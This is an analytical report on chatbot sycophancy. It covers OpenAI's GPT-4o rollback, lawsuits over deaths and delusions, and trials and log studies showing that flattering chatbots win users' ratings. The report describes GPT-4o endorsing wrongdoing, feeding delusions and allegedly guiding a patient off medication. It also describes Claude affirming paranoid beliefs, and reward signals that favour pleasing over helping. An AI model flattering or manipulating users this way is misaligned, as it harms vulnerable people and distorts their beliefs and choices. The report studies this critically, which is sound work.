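People in an A/B test normally see only their own conversations. After the launch, a user whose idea ChatGPT had called genius could go online and find that it had praised soggy cereal just as highly. This may partly explain why the public hated a version that test users had liked.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and the doubts of some expert testers. It launched HH because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was understandable, since a company that let a few testers veto anything that felt odd would release very little. But the testers thought the model tried too hard to please people, and the A/B test couldn't settle that doubt because such a model would please the users in the test.

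### What OpenAI promised

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence against the model is a tester's judgement. This policy would have stopped HH if managers had taken the testers seriously. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, improve its A/B tests, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

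OpenAI also promised to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback. This would help if OpenAI asked them what the chatbot had encouraged them to do. If it only asked whether they liked the new version, it would repeat the A/B test with people who probably like ChatGPT more than most users do.

OpenAI did not promise to stop training on feedback clicks. It argued, reasonably, that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user who marks down a wrong train time gives the company useful information, and discarding all such clicks would make some answers worse. OpenAI's first statement promised instead to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but didn't say how the company would measure it. If it uses return visits, it will need to follow users for longer than it did in April, because HH did well on those too.

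OpenAI also acknowledged that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before, and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

### Crises and growth targets

By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that tracking usage was controversial when the company began doing it in early 2023, because its researchers had cared mainly about whether a demonstration was impressive.

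Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation, and it told a corporate recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. OpenAI had not yet begun searching conversations for signs of distress, so it didn't know how common such exchanges were.

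These cases are serious, but they don't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis. The reporters could count only the people they heard about, so the true number could be much higher. Some of these people might also have fallen ill without ChatGPT. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't be the reason crises continued through the spring and summer. If sycophancy contributed to those crises, most of it must have come from GG and other versions of GPT-4o.

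OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The sample dates from after GPT-5, a less flattering model, became the default in August 2025, so it doesn't measure GPT-4o's effect. It also includes people who were ill before they started using ChatGPT.

Outside experts judged GPT-5 safer, but some users found it cold. In October, Turley declared a "code orange". He told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who had access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

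Two months earlier, OpenAI had written that its goal wasn't to hold people's attention. The target doesn't strictly contradict this, because it measures the number of users rather than the hours they spend, and faster or more accurate answers can also attract users. But Turley's complaint about the safer model suggests he saw a warmer personality as one way to reach the target. The same month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could again act more like a friend, saying the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues.

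On 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo. In it, he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). An Associated Press report in Newsday, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists speed, reliability and personalization as the priorities. The Journal later reported that the memo referred to user signals, which its article compares to the head-to-head choices that had helped make GPT-4o popular.

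This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was about to repeat its mistake. The published reports don't say how much weight Altman wanted to give these signals or what safeguards he had in mind. Faster and more reliable answers are good for users. Personalization could help or harm them, since a chatbot is more useful if it remembers a nut allergy but has more material for flattery if it remembers a user's grand theory. The "code red" was also less exceptional than it sounds. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company used the label whenever it wanted everyone to concentrate on one goal.

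### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to shut down GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days Altman agreed to keep it for paying customers. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still used it every day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. If the percentage refers to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, the number would be 800,000. Either figure probably understates the model's appeal, since GPT-4o was no longer the default and free users couldn't choose it.

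Many of these users were strongly attached to the model. One wrote that any chatbot can say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Others found GPT-5.2, the newest model, colder, and objected to safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. Some tried to copy GPT-4o by training another model on its answers.

It would be unfair to treat all of this as addiction to flattery. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help neurodivergent or socially ostracised people practise social skills, or track their thoughts as they would in a journal. Someone who had used one this way for a year would have good reason to object when a company took it away. There were also more ordinary complaints in August. One commenter in the forum thread *Adam Newgas's Shortform* argued that OpenAI had botched the GPT-5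 launch and left users with tighter limits and worse models, but agreed that reducing sycophancy had also brought many complaints.

The protests are better evidence of user benefit than a thumbs-up. They came from long-time users who could explain what GPT-4o did for them, which is much closer to a considered view than a click. But Carroll and colleagues' problem applies here, because months of conversation with GPT-4o may have shaped what these users wanted from a chatbot. The protests also came only from people who liked the model. Someone whose delusions it had fed might have warned against it, or might have been too ill to say anything.

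Users' distress at losing GPT-4o doesn't show whether it was good for them. A woman who loses a close friend and a man who gives up gambling may both be miserable for the first week. Six months later, she will probably still want her friend back, while he may be glad he stopped. OpenAI knew who would lose GPT-4o and when, so it could have asked those users about their sleep, friendships and work before the shutdown and again six months later.

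OpenAI now lets users choose how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT should be. This is a sensible response to differences in taste, since people who mocked HH and those who missed GPT-4o can each have a tone they like. But it does little to help a man who believes he has discovered a secret code in the news, because he may well choose the version that encourages him.

### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. In November, seven more plaintiffs sued, claiming that the company had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to The Independent's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* brought twelve cases together in February 2026. By 1 December 2026 there were 33, according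 to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated people to increase engagement and make them dependent.

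The families argue that ChatGPT is a defective product. In the petition that San Francisco Superior Court granted, they list its memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, "heightened sycophancy", and tendency to prolong conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that in the Raine case, OpenAI argued that any harm resulted at least partly from the teenager's misuse of ChatGPT. In other cases, it has said that the person used a version that is no longer available. This is true of GPT-4o, but it doesn't establish whether that version was safe when the person used it.

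Courts may decide some of these cases without deciding whether sycophancy hurt anyone. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes several unsettled questions, including whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and if a court agrees, the families may not be able to use product liability law. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, to continue its suit. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge was deciding whether the suit could run alongside another one over the same deaths, not whether ChatGPT had caused them.

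Even if the families win, their cases might provide little evidence about the effects of training on thumbs. To connect a death with the April reward, a plaintiff would have to show that the reward made the model more sycophantic, that this changed what it told the person, and that the person would otherwise have acted differently. Many of the complaints are broader. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, say that ChatGPT refused to advise him on drugs until GPT-4o arrived in 2024, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). If they are right, the problem began long before HH. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, more than nine months after HH was removed. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports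 that she died after GPT-4o allegedly planned her withdrawal from her medication.

The missing evidence could still come out in the lawsuits. The families' lawyers expect to go through terabytes of stored data during discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. If OpenAI ever compared versions of GPT-4o with and without the thumbs reward, the results may be in that data.

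## Controlled experiments on people who use chatbots

Researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots and compare how the groups fare, whereas a lawsuit starts with someone who was harmed and works back to the chatbot. Several trials have also recorded how much people liked the chatbot, or how much they thought it had helped, so researchers can test whether people do better with the version they prefer.

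### Conflicts and apologies

Someone asked on Reddit whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-voted reply said to take the rubbish with you. GPT-4o's answer, which The Decoder reprinted, called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts. It measured how often the models explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, as a share of the answers that took a clear position. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user 48% more than people did, from a human rate of 39%. On Reddit posts where the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong, they endorsed the poster 51% of the time. On statements describing harmful actions,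 such as faking a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the user 47% of the time.

The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, matches the average of the three numbers, so it is probably a gap in percentage points. A ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts because the researchers picked posts that people had condemned, which makes the human rate zero. A chatbot that disagreed with everybody would have scored perfectly on those posts. On the general requests, the typical model took a clear position in only 885 of 3,027 answers. Even so, the models sided with half of the people whom a crowd had judged to be wrong, which is a lot of agreement.

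The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had sided against them, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of getting approval instead of disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

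| | Imagined conflict, varying the tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying the stated source (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to apologise, and trusted the source of those replies more. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

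A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to these judgements when the content stayed the same. That fits the experiment on warm models, where training for warmth caused trouble because it also changed what the models said. Telling people that the reply came from an AI didn't protect them. They rated it lower than a reply that supposedly came from a person, but it influenced them just as much.

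The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues, at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, compared approval only with disapproval. They left out a neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval, so part of the gap could come from criticism making people more contrite. In the live chats, nobody checked who was at fault, and a woman who refuses to apologise to a brother who never repaid her may be right to refuse. The "dependence" in the paper's title means only that people intended to return after a single exchange. The researchers did not follow participants to see whether they made up with anyone.

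### Three weeks of agreement

Cheng and Lee later ran a longer trial with several of the Oxford researchers behind the warm-model experiment, this time including a neutral group. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

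After each conversation, people who used the sycophantic version felt better and more understood than those who used the neutral one. They also found the conversation more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. By the end, though, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). That difference is 0.20 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect. They had also moved 0.37 points closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice.

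The harm in this study was modest. Of the four main outcomes the team named in advance, only the preference for advice from the chatbot differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. People in the sycophantic group felt no less understood by other humans, were no less humble about their opinions and did not clearly think more highly of themselves. They spent as much time with others as before, and their general mood was no different. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so that result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it heavily.

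A further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, seems to conflict with Cheng's results. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to a neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. Blaming someone isn't the same as refusing to apologise, so both findings could be right. But together they suggest that some of Cheng's effect came from the disapproval expressed by the comparison chatbot. If so, a company that only removed the flattery would gain less than Cheng's figures imply. To make people more willing to apologise, the chatbot would have to tell them they were wrong, and they would probably rate it lower for that.

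The team also let 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the sycophantic version. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easier to talk to than the challenging one, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In side-by-side comparisons like those OpenAI collected from ChatGPT users, the sycophantic version would count as the winner. The reasons people gave are more informative than their choice, because they show that many wanted company more than advice.

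### Advice that people follow

Advice about an argument is unusual because it affects someone who isn't in the conversation. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied advice more broadly in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Two of the researchers also had ties to Limbic, which makes AI for mental health care. In July 2025, the researchers had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 95% of them answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

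Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about hobbies. The eight groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the chatbot had extra safety instructions, whether it was meant to give concrete advice, and whether it had personal information about the user.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. These are self-reports, and some people may have claimed to follow the advice because they thought they should have.

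Following the advice did not leave the problem groups better off than the hobby group. Straight after the conversation, their wellbeing was 0.09 lower than the hobby group's on a score that combined ten questionnaires. Two to three weeks later, the gap was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. A similar share of each group, between 6% and 8%, had moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety.

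People who followed the advice gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale when asked whether it had made them feel better. This would look like success in a satisfaction survey, but the difference was just as large in the hobby group. Acting on almost any suggestion may be good for people, or those who follow advice may be people whose lives were about to improve anyway. Luettgau and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations because they couldn't randomly assign people to follow the advice.

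The trial also doesn't show that AI advice is useless, because every participant talked to a chatbot and there was no comparison group that had no conversation. A general wellbeing score can miss the benefits of advice. A man who has a mole checked at a chatbot's suggestion may benefit enormously without feeling any happier three weeks later.

The advice was also safer than it would normally have been, because a second model screened every reply and replaced the potentially harmful ones, which would otherwise have reached 22 of the 2,302 participants. The low number is reassuring about ordinary users who have one short conversation. It is little evidence about someone in a crisis who talks to ChatGPT all night, which the team deliberately avoided studying.

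Giving the chatbot access to personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Wellbeing at the follow-up was slightly higher with this access than without it, but no higher than in the hobby group. In an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot had flattered them more were also more likely to follow its advice. This is only a correlation, but if flattery does make people more compliant, training that increases it would affect what users do as well as how they rate the chatbot.

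Expert ratings are more favourable to AI advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared chatbots' answers with top-voted Reddit replies in two studies with 210 participants. They ranked the chatbots higher overall and on effectiveness and warmth. They also preferred GPT-4o to the less flattering GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. People may therefore like an answer for reasons other than flattery, and the crowd on Reddit does not necessarily give better advice. But these results are also ratings, and nobody in the studies had to act on the advice.

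### Loneliness and attachment

A lonely person who talks to a chatbot in the evening may want only the conversation. It is then much harder to tell whether the person benefits from the chatbot or is only pleased with it, so researchers running a trial have to look at the rest of the person's life.

Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of chatting (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's own choice). MIT and OpenAI ran the trial together. Four of the 11 authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so this isn't independent evidence.

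People spent the most time with the engaging voice, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues estimated that people who used the engaging voice ended the month slightly less lonely than the text group, by 0.03 on a four-point scale, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.11 on a five-point scale. This suggests that extra engagement is not simply harmful.

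Adjusting for time makes this result hard to interpret, because it compares people who talked for equally long when the engaging voice got people to talk for longer. In every group, those who talked more also tended to end up lonelier and more dependent, and to see less of other people. If the extra time caused some of that, then adjusting for time hides part of the voice's effect. But the extra time might instead have resulted from whatever made people lonelier. A participant whose partner left in the second week would probably talk to ChatGPT more and be lonelier at the end, whatever ChatGPT said. The researchers randomly assigned the voice but not how long people talked, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

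The same caution applies to participants' opinions of the chatbot. Those who trusted it more were more dependent on it, and those who saw it as a friend also spent less time with people. Trust and friendship, which a company might take as signs of a good product, were associated with worse outcomes in this trial, but it can't show that they caused those outcomes.

Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly across all groups over the month. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could be due to holidays or the time of year. This gap in the design is a bigger concern than OpenAI's involvement, because the published results link heavy use of OpenAI's product to loneliness and dependence, which the company is unlikely to have invented.

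A British trial varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a behaviour or subtract to weaken it. The coldest version was formal and avoided closeness, the middle one was the unaltered model, and the warmest actively sought a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The team also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political subjects, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

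*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that the relationship-seeking behaviour affected some measures of attachment. Memory made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool, but made no difference to how appealing they found it or to their social and emotional health. Ibrahim's team cites the trial alongside its own as one in which the chatbot's style didn't change people's emotional wellbeing. Attachment could still raise a company's retention figures, even though the trial found no gain in people's health. However, the participants were carrying out a daily assignment, and people who seek out a companion by choice may respond differently.

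Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied memory in a five-day trial. They gave 992 people relationship advice from a chatbot that either had no personal information about them, remembered their earlier sessions, or knew their answers to a long questionnaire. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful and competent they thought it was, changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. A company that introduced memory and then watched its ratings for a week could easily credit the feature with a change that would have happened anyway. The trial was short, and Google offers personalisation in its own products. In an early pilot, the team noticed that the model was escalating the emotional content of conversations, and they instructed it to stop before the main trial began. The results therefore come from a more careful version of the chatbot.

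### Where people did benefit

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on AI companions, describes experiments in which talking to one reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a chatbot built for tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People felt less lonely largely because they felt heard, which is also why people liked the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim's trial. When users want short-term relief from loneliness, a high rating is probably accurate.

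The results depend heavily on what the chatbot is compared with, though. In another trial in the review, people texted every day with either an AI companion or a randomly chosen human peer, and those with the human peer became less lonely. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison wasn't entirely fair. Still, a user who is grateful for the chatbot can't know whether a month of texting a person would have helped more.

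The review also reports a six-week trial of a companion app designed for wellbeing. College students who got the app ended up with better emotional and general wellbeing than those who didn't. The trials of advice and of ChatGPT's voices had no comparison group without a chatbot. The students in the app trial knew which group they were in, so some of the improvement may have come from expecting it. Even so, the result gives some support to designing for wellbeing from the start. Luettgau's team reports that many researchers are studying purpose-built mental health chatbots but have not yet agreed on their long-term effects.

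### Programmers who felt faster

Researchers can test people's judgement more rigorously at work, where they can time tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor with Claude models from early 2025.

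Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

These people were experts, with an average of five years on the projects in question, and they could run the code to see whether it worked. But they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. A thumbs-up and Cursor's measure of how much code programmers keep have the same limitation.

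Sixteen programmers is a small sample, and plausible slowdowns ranged from 2% to 39%. The programmers also worked on large, mature projects that they knew very well, where an assistant helps them less than it would help a newcomer.

The result is also out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also been in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a plausible range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 newcomers were 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both ranges include zero, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than these estimates.

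METR could no longer get people to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided, and these were probably the tasks where AI helped most. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others refused to take part, though the cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably contributed. Some programmers now do something else while several AI agents work, so it is unclear how long a task takes.

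This reluctance is decent evidence that the tools work, since people who know their trade are turning down money to avoid working without them. It is not proof, because the programmers in the first trial were also convinced that the tools worked, and they were wrong. People may also prefer AI because it makes work less tiring, which is a real benefit even when it saves no time. One programmer compared going back to working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

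Estimates of the current gain still rely heavily on opinion. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people reported a median threefold gain in speed and a smaller gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the gain in value of any group, possibly because they remembered the first trial. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His conclusion depends on each new line of code being worth as much as an old one, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

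By early 2026, the programmers were probably right that AI made them faster, though they may have misjudged by how much. The earlier trial still matters because it showed that a group of skilled programmers had been wrong about this, which their ratings alone would not have revealed.

### When ratings mislead

Users' ratings of emotional support seem fairly reliable as a measure of how they feel at the time, but poor at predicting how they will feel over the following month. Someone who says that a chatbot made her feel heard is almost certainly right, and feeling heard can relieve loneliness. But Ibrahim's participants felt better after each conversation with the sycophantic version, and three weeks of these conversations had no measurable effect on their general mood. If versions of a chatbot differ a lot in how much people like them but hardly at all in how they affect wellbeing, training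 on ratings will mostly select for likeability. That may be harmless for the average user. The trials don't show whether it is harmless for people in crisis, because they mostly leave out these users, for whom an agreeable answer could be most dangerous.

Ratings are most likely to mislead when users ask for personal advice, particularly about someone else. In Cheng's live chats, approval raised the rating of the replies and lowered people's willingness to repair the relationship by about the same amount. The person who was owed the apology could not rate the replies. Advice about a job application is less of a problem, because the user eventually finds out whether she got the interview and could rate the advice then. If she asks about a quarrel with her sister, she may never learn that her sister was waiting for a call.

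Ratings are most useful for tasks that people can check. But a programmer who runs the code learns only whether the tool did the job. To know whether the tool helped, he would also need to know how he would have done without it. To make that comparison, METR had to assign AI use at random and time the work.

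## What logs of real conversations show about ratings

Companies' logs include people in crisis, whom trials mostly leave out. They also record how people rate a chatbot when no researcher has asked them to use it. But nobody assigned these users to one version or another, so logs are weaker evidence of cause and effect than trials are.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 work on sycophancy tests. Two of the paper's four researchers worked at Anthropic, so the paper is largely a company's study of its own product, although the results are unfavourable to Claude.

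### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about her situation, makes value judgements that don't match her values, or acts against those values. In their example, she is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or press her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. It might also write a public comment for her that doesn't reflect her views.

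A transcript rarely shows a person's real values, so the team mostly measured whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. It graded the potential for each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, leaving a small factual error uncorrected is mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. For judgements and actions, the grade depends on how much the user hands over to Claude. Regularly asking it what to do about important decisions is moderate, and letting it decide across many parts of life is severe.

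Language models read the conversations to protect privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded those with little relevance, such as ordinary coding, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the remaining 110,233. Opus also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted judgements and for distorted actions was less common, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Opus found signs of an actual distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and of an actual distorted action in 0.018%, but found no actual distorted judgements.

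These averages include programming conversations, which made up about 40% of use and rarely had the problem. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

In the conversations involving distorted beliefs, Claude seldom made things up. More often, it agreed with what the user already suspected, and the user then built on that agreement. Some people who believed they were being stalked described technical glitches and coincidences, which Claude treated as proof. Other users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me".

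A reader commenting under the study's announcement, *disempowerment patterns in real world ai usage*, questions how informative such a rate is. A human adviser who talked fewer than 10 people in 10,000 out of their own judgement would be doing well. But good advice that slowly weakens people's habit of deciding for themselves might be far more common, and it is unclear how anyone would score it.

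### Ratings before and after acting

Sharma and colleagues also examined a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, judgements or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it isn't just because people who talk about relationships give more generous ratings.

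This doesn't show that the distortion caused the thumbs-up. A frightened user may have given it because Claude was kind, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Cheng's randomised experiments are better evidence that a chatbot's approval itself raises ratings.

Ratings were above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values. The classifier identified the second group by looking for expressions of regret, so it mostly picked out people who were already unhappy. It would have missed someone who sent a message Claude had written, lost a friend and never mentioned it to Claude. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence that people correct their ratings once they have seen the result, which would be a good reason to ask for ratings later.

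Ratings were also low for distorted judgements, but this result deserves little weight because the team had found no such cases in the December sample and had no confirmed example to check the classifier against.

The result for beliefs is more informative, because people who have been misled usually don't know it. Many of these users thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and they might give the same thumbs-up if asked again a month later.

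### A preference model that doesn't object

Sharma and colleagues also tested an Anthropic reward model (they call it a preference model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and the team kept the 360 that were best at provoking one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model selected the answer it scored highest from larger and larger groups of them. The share of disempowering answers among those selected barely changed as the groups grew, whereas it would have fallen if the model had discouraged such answers.

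This is better than the thumbs ratings would suggest, but it means the preference model offers little protection. The test also depends on a debatable definition of disempowering. In one example, a parent whose three-year-old is screaming asks whether to turn the television back on. Both answers say to keep it off. The first gives firm instructions and scores 1.246, while the second adds that the parent knows the child best and scores 0.559. The researchers' grader classifies the first as disempowering, though many parents would want that answer during a tantrum, and it is hard to see how it would hurt them.

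The overall result combines cases like this with ones involving conspiracy theories and paranoia, where a confident reply can do much more damage. The grader was also inconsistent. It sometimes rated answers with identical advice differently because only one included a phrase like "you know best". A preference model could learn to add that phrase without becoming safer.

### What people write next

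We can learn more from users' next messages than from their clicks. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers looked for praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, saying the answer is wrong, explaining how to correct it, and asking for something it left out.

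Researchers labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. Such feedback was far more common than hearts on Meta's chatbot. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. The sample is small, though, and leaves out people who stopped after one answer, either because it gave them everything they needed or because it was useless.

Some of the praise was also a bad guide to how a chatbot should behave. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read some of these conversations and found users praising the chatbot for going along with improper requests, or encouraging it to break its safety rules. In the Chatbot Arena data, the prompts that led to praise were the worst written on average, but in WildChat they were the best. Praise could therefore come from users who were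 testing the chatbot's limits as well as from those who had solved a hard problem with its help.

Finding this feedback automatically is difficult. With Liu and colleagues' improved instructions, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of it in full conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

### When training on complaints helps

The team then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts where users had complained, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained two small open models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the results. For comparison, they also trained on new answers to random prompts. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and WildBench, which contains longer and harder requests. These are the results with WildChat data:

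| Training answers | Vicuna, short | Vicuna, hard | Mistral, short | Mistral, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Prompts with complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Prompts with complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint gave the best results of any training on short questions but the worst on hard requests, where Vicuna did worse than before training. Much of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who write long, precise requests want them followed closely, while training on complaints teaches the chatbot to guess at unstated wishes.

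Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is good and the AI judges are at fault. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions and had another model plant errors in them. One planted error removed the condition from a database command, so it would delete every user instead of only inactive users. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without a simulated complaint. The team also used 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

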